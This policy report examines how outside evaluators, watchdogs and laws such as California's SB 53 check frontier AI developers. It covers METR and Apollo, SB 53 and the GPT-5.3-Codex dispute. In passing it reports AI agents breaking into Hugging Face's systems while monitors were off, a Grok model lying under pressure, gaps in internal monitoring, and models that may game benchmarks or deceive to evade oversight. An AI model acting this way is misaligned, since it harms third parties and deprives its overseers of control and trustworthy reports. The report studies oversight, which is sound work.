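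In an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found gaps, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a further assessment of monitoring, which would be a good opportunity to check the fixes. Without a second test, the public has only OpenAI's word that they work.

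### How much assurance do these arrangements give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far an audit's conclusions depend on believing the company. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, so an audit at any level could find excellent or terrible practices.

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company says without checking it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions.

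METR's review of 20 October belongs near the bottom of AAL-1, because it depended on one document Anthropic wrote. The Hugging Face investigation was stronger. Six days on site is short even for AAL-1, but the investigators checked for themselves whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts, and found that it had not.

The study of research acceleration comes closer to AAL-2 in its length, interviews and internal data, but it covers only one question. METR learned a great deal about the pace of research, but the study was not meant to establish whether Anthropic secures its models well or follows its own release rules. The dropped check on computing power would have given METR a slightly broader view of the company.

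Apollo's work at OpenAI could also reach the depth of AAL-2 on its four claims, but this depends heavily on who chooses the material. OpenAI says it will provide "selected" models and checkpoints in the first stage. If OpenAI picks the sample, a clean result will be much weaker evidence, especially for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single omitted record could disprove. Apollo could ask for a full inventory and pick its own sample.

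METR's team inside Anthropic probably has the best chance of carrying out something like a full AAL-2 assessment, because it has general access to internal tools. To do so, METR would need to examine Anthropic's security and decision-making as well as its models. An agreed standard to judge them against would also help. Solaiman warned in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than Apollo finds at OpenAI, this could easily be because METR had more access.

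The findings of all these assessments can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when they no longer hold. METR's conclusion on catastrophic risk concerned models from 15 July, but readers received it nearly four months later. The test of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and METR published the results on 22 October. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a finding may no longer describe how safe a company is by the time readers see it. Continuous access should help, because an evaluator who is already inside can update a finding without negotiating a new visit.

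### What should a review make public?

Evaluators and companies disagree about whether it is enough for a trusted outsider to see the evidence and publish a verdict.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest argument for publishing the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, wrote it in a personal capacity. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that readers should not also have to trust them to make every difficult scientific judgement correctly. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too new for anyone's judgement to deserve that much confidence.

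She gives three reasons. Rival companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing the details privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Other people can judge an evaluator's quality only if they can see how it reached its conclusions. Otherwise, a company could pick a lenient evaluator and nobody would notice.

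Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. METR's assignment at OpenAI suits this approach, because METR can choose what to look for within the run. Apollo's assignment is closer to verification, but its four claims are specific enough to refute. Both approaches are useful, because testing a fixed claim makes it harder for a company to change the subject, and an open search can find a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about.

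Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. On this view, embedded evaluators address the problem by examining the withheld material and telling the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

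This is a serious argument, especially in a study of dangerously fast progress, because publishing a technique that doubles the speed of research could make every competitor faster. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The argument is also much stronger for withholding a description of how Anthropic overcame a bottleneck than for withholding an estimate of overall algorithmic progress. The estimate gives a rival less to copy, though it might encourage one to invest more.

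Past redactions show that a company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will remove. In the exercise with four companies behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In October, Anthropic could veto a whole review but changed nothing of substance. It had no more power in November, yet it removed most of the best evidence. The main difference was how much METR had seen. An evaluator who reads only a company's polished argument learns few secrets that it could reveal, and deeper access makes conflict over publication more likely.

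The October terms may do little to resolve this. Anthropic can now redact only material in preset categories, but it interprets those categories itself and lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. It could probably have justified many of the November redactions under the new rules.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a shorter version. That would prevent managers from hiding a bad finding from their own board, but it would not let outside scientists challenge the analysis. A second evaluator could do so by reading the evidence withheld from the public and publishing its own conclusion. If the two evaluators disagreed, readers would learn that the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, even if they could not see why.

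A company and its evaluator could also agree on an expiry date for each redaction. A forecast for an unreleased model may be sensitive in November but of little use to rivals a year later. Publishing it then would be too late to influence an immediate decision about that model, but it would let outsiders check whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound.

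## How independent are the groups that do the checking?

An evaluator that is free to publish an unwelcome finding may still hesitate to do so. METR was unusually frank about this in its May 2026 report on AI agents at four companies. No company could veto the report, but each could have silently withdrawn at any point before approving the use of its information. METR says it offered this option, and was slow to object to redactions, partly because it needs good working relationships with companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions.

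Readers can't judge METR's decisions to leave out claims without seeing those claims. Most careful writers would leave out a weak claim that doesn't affect their conclusions, but a claim may seem weaker to someone who needs the company's cooperation next year.

### The parts of independence

A group can be independent in some respects and heavily dependent in others, so it helps to ask about each separately:

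- Money: who supports the evaluator, including with free services, and would the support stop after a bad finding?
- Access: can the company end it?
- Social and career ties: are the evaluators friends, former colleagues or possible future employees of the people they assess?
- Scope: who chooses the questions and the material?
- Publication: who can remove or delay findings?
- Capacity: does the evaluator have enough skilled staff to notice what the company hasn't pointed out? A group with no ties to a company still depends on it if only the company can explain the evidence.

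Evaluators differ much more in their funding than in scope and publication, where companies keep a lot of control. METR is funded mainly by donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Its policy used to be less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

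Epoch AI's *Our funding* discloses that the research group receives money from large AI companies, including Google. This matters less for Epoch's work on general trends in AI than it would for an investigation of Google. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, the think tank that promotes AI auditing, accepted a donation from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. The donation gives AVERI no obvious reason to be lenient with developers, but the insurer would benefit if more companies had to buy audits.

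Commercial ties can be harder to interpret. Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. A rival may therefore own part of a company that assesses OpenAI, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) appeared on a website that also advertises Watcher, Apollo's own monitoring product. If a developer that Apollo assesses bought Watcher, Apollo would risk losing a customer by criticising it.

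METR has also agreed to assess a government body that it lists as a funder, the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review of the institute's July incident. METR doesn't publish how much the institute gave, though it could easily do so in the review.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

When Amodei pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, he gave METR as an example. He said they would verify, among other things, that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no and gives five reasons.

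Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably disqualify METR. METR's best reply is that it has publicly criticised Anthropic this year, both for inadequate evidence on automated research and for how the company described the speed of its own progress. Social ties evidently don't stop METR from criticising AI companies, but they could still make its criticism milder. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This is a good idea, and would persuade sceptics more than another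 statement from METR.

The next objection is that METR is too small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, few of them working directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website now names 25 technical staff. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, so if all of them are technical, Anthropic already takes up about a quarter of that group. A small team can still answer a narrow question well, and it can find a common problem by checking a random sample. But at a company of Anthropic's size, six people can't provide the continuous supervision that the comparison with banks suggests.

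Gyges also regards METR's free use of companies' models as payment in kind. The amounts are large. METR (2026) reports that thieves used about $600,000 of its free credits over three weeks in March. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal usage is so heavy and it wasn't paying the bill. Credits for an assessment are defensible, because nobody can evaluate a model without using it and METR can't pay salaries with credits. This argument is weaker for the ongoing access that, according to Barnes, several companies provide for METR's other research. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to find the money or do less research. METR could publish the value of the credits it receives from each company every year.

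The argument about donors is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation METR split from. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but says METR later received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

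METR can reply that it now has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Donors who worry about AI might also welcome alarming findings, even about a company they have invested in. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expects defenders to add that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He thinks this doesn't resolve the concern, because people would distrust similar ties among donors, companies and inspectors in the oil industry. METR's donor list isn't enough to settle how independent it is, because the list gives no amounts and includes pooled funds without naming their contributors.

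Finally, Anthropic can tell METR to leave. This is probably the strongest objection, because it would apply equally to a large evaluator with no friends in the industry, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR has some protection because expelling it would embarrass Anthropic. But Anthropic can narrow a project with much less attention, as it did when it dropped METR's check on how the company divided its computing power.

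METR has never claimed as much for itself as Amodei claimed for it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not intended to claim to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". So Gyges is largely right about the comparison with bank supervisors. METR can still provide valuable evidence about Anthropic, as long as nobody relies on it to restrain the company.

### Researchers who change sides

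People move regularly between developers and evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its May report, which covered OpenAI. Barnes, who also used to work at OpenAI, sold her shares in the company to reduce conflicts with METR's work. She had signed a non-disparagement clause when she left, but more recent legal advice suggested that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors. He also co-founded the insurance company that donated to AVERI.

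Evaluators may need this expertise, since former employees know which records exist and when an explanation sounds wrong. Barnes argues that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train models, so METR has to recruit people who could otherwise work for those companies. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), which expresses hope that demand for independent verification will build more of it elsewhere.

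The other reading is capture, in which the checkers come to share the interests and assumptions of those they check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators and developers often share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce an intellectual "monoculture". This can cause problems even if everyone is honest, because nobody will look for a risk that they all consider far-fetched.

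Both readings are plausible, but someone who hopes to join a company has more reason to please it than someone who has left and sold their shares. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. To its credit, METR disclosed this itself. But the test in METR's conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment, and in this case many would.

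METR could still answer "No" to the relevant question on its AEF-1 checklist, because the question covers only people who work for the company and the evaluator at the same time. AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It has no specific question about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Forum could add a similar rule to AEF-1 in a few lines.

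### Does public evidence reduce the need for trust?

An evaluator's friendships and funding would matter less if the public could see the evidence. In September, Cotra, who works for METR, argued for publishing it because she thinks the science is too young for "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with agreed rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on alignment benchmarks may have learned only to do well on benchmarks. No company's public safety claims cover all the important questions, so an evaluator could verify every claim a company made and still miss a major risk.

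Cotra hopes that published evidence will help the industry develop shared standards, which she thinks will probably need international enforcement.

If METR's staff were too fond of Anthropic, a sceptic would find a published verdict hard to use but could repeat the analysis with the underlying data. Publishing the data protects readers from an evaluator's poor judgement much better than from its choice of what to investigate. Cotra considers METR's report on the Hugging Face incident fairly transparent, but even that report left out METR's code and the prompts it gave the AI model that did most of the reading. A company's control over publication can also prevent such checks, as it largely did in METR's November study of Anthropic.

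Other writers worry more about the harm a weak audit can do. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists risks including false confidence and "safety washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches can be harmful and that industry-led audits undermine better efforts. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that companies should have to prove their work is safe, whereas evaluators let them continue until somebody demonstrates a danger.

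Publishing the evidence reduces the risk of false confidence but doesn't remove it, because few people will read a long technical report, and a company can tell everyone else that outsiders have examined its models. Manheim and colleagues want boards to set standards for audits, while Cotra thinks the field lacks the shared understanding that safety standards require. These positions can be combined, because a board could already write rules on payment, conflicts of interest and redaction without knowing how to measure a model's intentions.

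### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that incentives can corrupt an audit comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. The state required certain polluting plants to have regular audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid themselves.

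The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the pollution measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their measurements had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in the air), when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in that system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

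This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can give false assurance on a large scale, and that better rules can change their behaviour. It doesn't show exactly how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced several together.

AI evaluators face some of the same pressures. Companies choose who gets access, so even an evaluator that takes no fee may want to be invited back. The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney, but no instrument can measure whether a model would resist human control. A second evaluator may therefore disagree with the first for honest reasons. Back-checks would work better on more routine parts of an assessment, such as an evaluator's search for incidents, where a checker can plant some and see whether the search finds them.

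Of the Gujarat results, the fall in pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI, because Gujarat's regulator received the audits and could close a plant that broke the rules. An honest report on an AI company often goes to readers who have no such power. Gujarat also had enough auditors for random assignment to make sense, while only a few groups can assess a frontier developer.

### Redesigning the system

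Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that resembles the one in Gujarat but adds several institutions. Its evaluators would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies licensed to assess whether an AI system meets stated requirements. One body would grant the licences and review the evaluators' work. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the pooled money.

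Pooled funding would keep a group's next payment from depending on a favourable finding, provided that companies could not stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up. Kalkar and colleagues prefer the model of the American board that oversees company auditors, which funds itself through a compulsory levy. That is a good precedent for the levy but not for the rest of the plan, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

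If a third party assigned evaluators, companies could not shop around for a lenient one. A company could object that the chosen group was unqualified or had a documented conflict of interest, but it could not pick the replacement. Third-party assignment would help little at first if the few qualified groups shared donors and former colleagues. The proposed fund would therefore also pay for training and help new groups enter the field.

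The plan also protects the scope of an assessment. Evaluators would record their questions and methods before starting and explain any later changes, so a company could not quietly get a question dropped. They could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which would keep a company from passing by withholding records. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, would fail this condition if it earned significant fees from helping its own clients use Claude.

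Cooling-off periods would deal with career ties, but a strict rule could exclude the people who best understand a company. Bak-Coleman notes that American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines let a panellist with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar compromise by letting a recent OpenAI employee explain the company's systems but giving colleagues the final say on the findings. Evaluators could also ban job talks with a company while they are assessing it. They would lose little expertise and avoid the most obvious conflict.

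Duplicate reviews are probably the best way to find out whether social ties affect conclusions. A second team, with different donors and few former employees of the company, could analyse the same data without seeing the first team's report. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for replication that neither companies nor the original evaluators could block. The second team need not repeat the whole review, since checking even a random tenth of the transcripts could show whether the first team had been too lenient.

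California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official IVO status, but it doesn't require developers to use IVOs. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by outside auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies. Licensing evaluators could make their independence easier to check, but a lax licensing body would only make weak evaluators look more credible.

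*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations. This would give evaluators more authority over access, but governments would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

Most of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet, and some would take years to build. But the measures that need no new institution, such as recording the questions in advance and banning sales to assessed companies, could start with the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues' affiliations include evaluation organisations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

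### Evaluators' own security

Companies will be reluctant to show secrets to an evaluator that can't protect them, and their reluctance is justified if the evaluator is careless. METR's two security incidents in 2026 are a useful test of how seriously it takes protecting companies' secrets.

The theft of credits in March began with an app that a researcher had put on the internet from a personal cloud account. A flaw in the app switched off its login check without warning. The researcher had no access to confidential models or data, so the damage was mainly financial. METR's rule that limits sensitive information to those who need it probably prevented a much worse breach.

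The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing secrets. Attackers probed METR's systems for some time and tried to phish its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any private data.

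METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It already had security tests and audits at least once a year, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a common security credential that covers the design of an organisation's controls at one moment. Now that METR has staff inside Anthropic, it could reasonably aim for the more demanding Type II, which examines whether the controls worked over a period of months.

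A company could also use security as an excuse to keep out an evaluator it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body, or a contractor it chooses, inspect evaluators' security. An evaluator that passed could demand the evidence it needed, and one that mishandled secrets could lose its licence.

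## How do watchdogs hold companies to what they have published?

Unlike embedded evaluators, watchdogs who work from a company's published promises don't need its permission. Since a California law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, they have also been able to argue that breaking some of those promises is illegal.

### From a saved web page to a complaint

The watchdog first saves a dated copy of the promise, since a company can edit its website at any time. It then uses the exact wording to work out what triggers the promise, what the company must do and by when. When the company releases a model, the watchdog compares the promise with that model's safety report.

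If something seems missing, the watchdog asks the company about it. The company may point to a document the watchdog overlooked, and its answer puts on record an explanation the company can't easily change later. The watchdog then publishes the promise, the evidence and the answer together. In a serious case, it can also complain to a regulator or sue.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes how The Midas Project did most of this with Google. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent.

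The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had probably been running on that model.

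The inference is plausible but unproven. Deep Think uses more computing power on each question than Gemini 3 Pro normally does, which may explain some of the difference in scores. Still, when the group asked a second time, it learned of evaluations that Google had not mentioned in its first answer. The exchange also shows a limit of the method, since a missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped the work.

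### Trackers and scorecards

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. A tracker like this lets readers follow one promise over time and check the evidence themselves.

Scorecards combine many judgements into a grade. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of uncontrolled AI. Outside experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

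Critics object that a company can raise its grade by publishing a longer framework and answering the survey, without making any model safer. This objection gained some force in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face seven months after the company had shared first place. Experts who graded OpenAI on public documents could not have known that it would leave its monitors off during the relevant tests. In the index's defence, a C+ is hardly an endorsement, and outsiders can't check a company that publishes nothing.

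Scorecards would be more useful if they graded separately whether a promise exists, how strict it is, and how good the evidence is that the company kept it. Suppose one company scores 9, 3 and 2 out of ten on these, and another scores 4, 5 and 5. Readers who saw only the total, 14 for both, couldn't tell that the first company had mostly produced documents.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 gives some of these documents legal force. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company may change its framework but must publish and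 explain any significant change within 30 days.

The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, lists major cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples. The final text is narrower, counting loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

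The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it under this law. Watchdogs can't easily find out whether the company reported it, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. A $1 million fine for a company of that value is like a $1 fine for someone with $730,000. Fines for several violations would add up to more, and an official finding that a company broke its safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. The law creates no liability for harm caused by AI, so victims gain no new right to compensation.

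No one is required to inspect a company to see whether it follows its framework. Gallagher explains that legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so they gave legal weight to the companies' voluntary frameworks and left both the contents and the checking to the companies. The state is therefore likely to learn of a violation only if the company admits it, an employee reports it or an outsider notices. California's licensing scheme for evaluators doesn't change this, since it is voluntary for developers.

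SB 53 does give watchdogs more that they can check than European law would. Wiener's office points out that companies send their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's AI Act, while California's less detailed disclosures are public. Some people also see the lack of prescribed standards as an advantage. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but wants an expert body to write them instead of the companies, as one does in American accounting.

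### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

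| Question | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When does the framework require these safeguards? | When a model reaches "High" for cybersecurity | Only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods; the wording is "ambiguous" |
| Did OpenAI leave something out? | Yes, it released the model without the required safeguards | No, the model completed the full testing and approval process, and the safeguards did not apply |
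| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI can't rule it out, since an earlier and weaker model already led tests of autonomous work | No, according to indirect tests and the judgement of its experts |
| Did OpenAI break SB 53? | Yes, by failing to follow its own framework | No, it is "confident in our compliance" |

The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that worked on SB 53, who read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two other writers on AI safety, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model, though it could have amended the framework beforehand. A rule does little to restrain a company that can interpret unclear wording in its own favour on the day the rule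 applies.

The safety report itself does not help OpenAI much. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The evidence on autonomy is more balanced. OpenAI tested for it but admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute measures. The Midas Project's point about the earlier model makes the result less convincing, but it doesn't show that the new model could work alone long enough to meet OpenAI's definition.

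A court would have to consider separately whether OpenAI followed its framework and whether it misled the public by saying that it had. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread the framework, it would have a good defence to the second charge, because the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith. That exception doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework. The Midas Project would not need to show that the model had harmed anyone.

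Nobody has publicly settled the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no ruling or penalty over the release is publicly known.

### Two other ways to escape a promise

AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs, had found a simpler case the year before. In August 2025, xAI published a policy of not deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The Information first reported Stein-Perlman's finding in the week California's governor signed SB 53, three months before the law took effect.

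According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That is a poor excuse, since Gallagher describes the policy as covering models generally, and a dishonest coding agent can do more damage than a dishonest chatbot. The case against xAI was easier to establish than the one against OpenAI because xAI had published both a numerical limit and the model's result, so one person could find the discrepancy by comparing the two documents.

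A company can also rewrite its promise. Gallagher considers Anthropic the most important example. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them, so passing an audit against it would mean little. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and removed its promise to pause.

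Anthropic's defence is that it could not hold back alone. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His explanation counts against very strict promises, because a company that would have to stop work after finding a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it.

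Watchdogs can show exactly what Anthropic changed, but they can't call an openly announced change a breach. They can still use SB 53 if a company misdescribes a voluntary policy, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers how the company manages catastrophic risk in general.

### The LASST lawsuit

Because watchdogs can't sue under SB 53, some have turned to older laws. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

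LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST also considers it unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). As evidence, LASST cites an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence.

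Knowledge will probably be the hardest thing to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on a Californian law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused harm autonomously. But a court could reject that defence and still find that nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. LASST therefore alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness". It can point to the staff who saw the warning signs in May and June. They had good reason to worry about what the agents might do next, though no public evidence shows that any of them expected an attack on Hugging Face.

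LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association, which had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the work to serve the organisation's existing mission and to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST's briefings could meet that test, but OpenAI could still dispute the injury because LASST spent fewer hours and bringing lawsuits is part of its normal work.

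Hugging Face would not have this problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that he went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting, and he thought there were "structural reasons" for this.

LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages. Most such access is already illegal, so the order's main benefit would be that LASST could return to court if OpenAI disobeyed. But the word "knowingly" might weaken the order, because OpenAI could claim it didn't know about another attack that nobody noticed.

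OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, and no rulings have been reported, including on LASST's standing. If the case proceeds, LASST could seek internal documents and question the staff who were on call on 27 June, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow.

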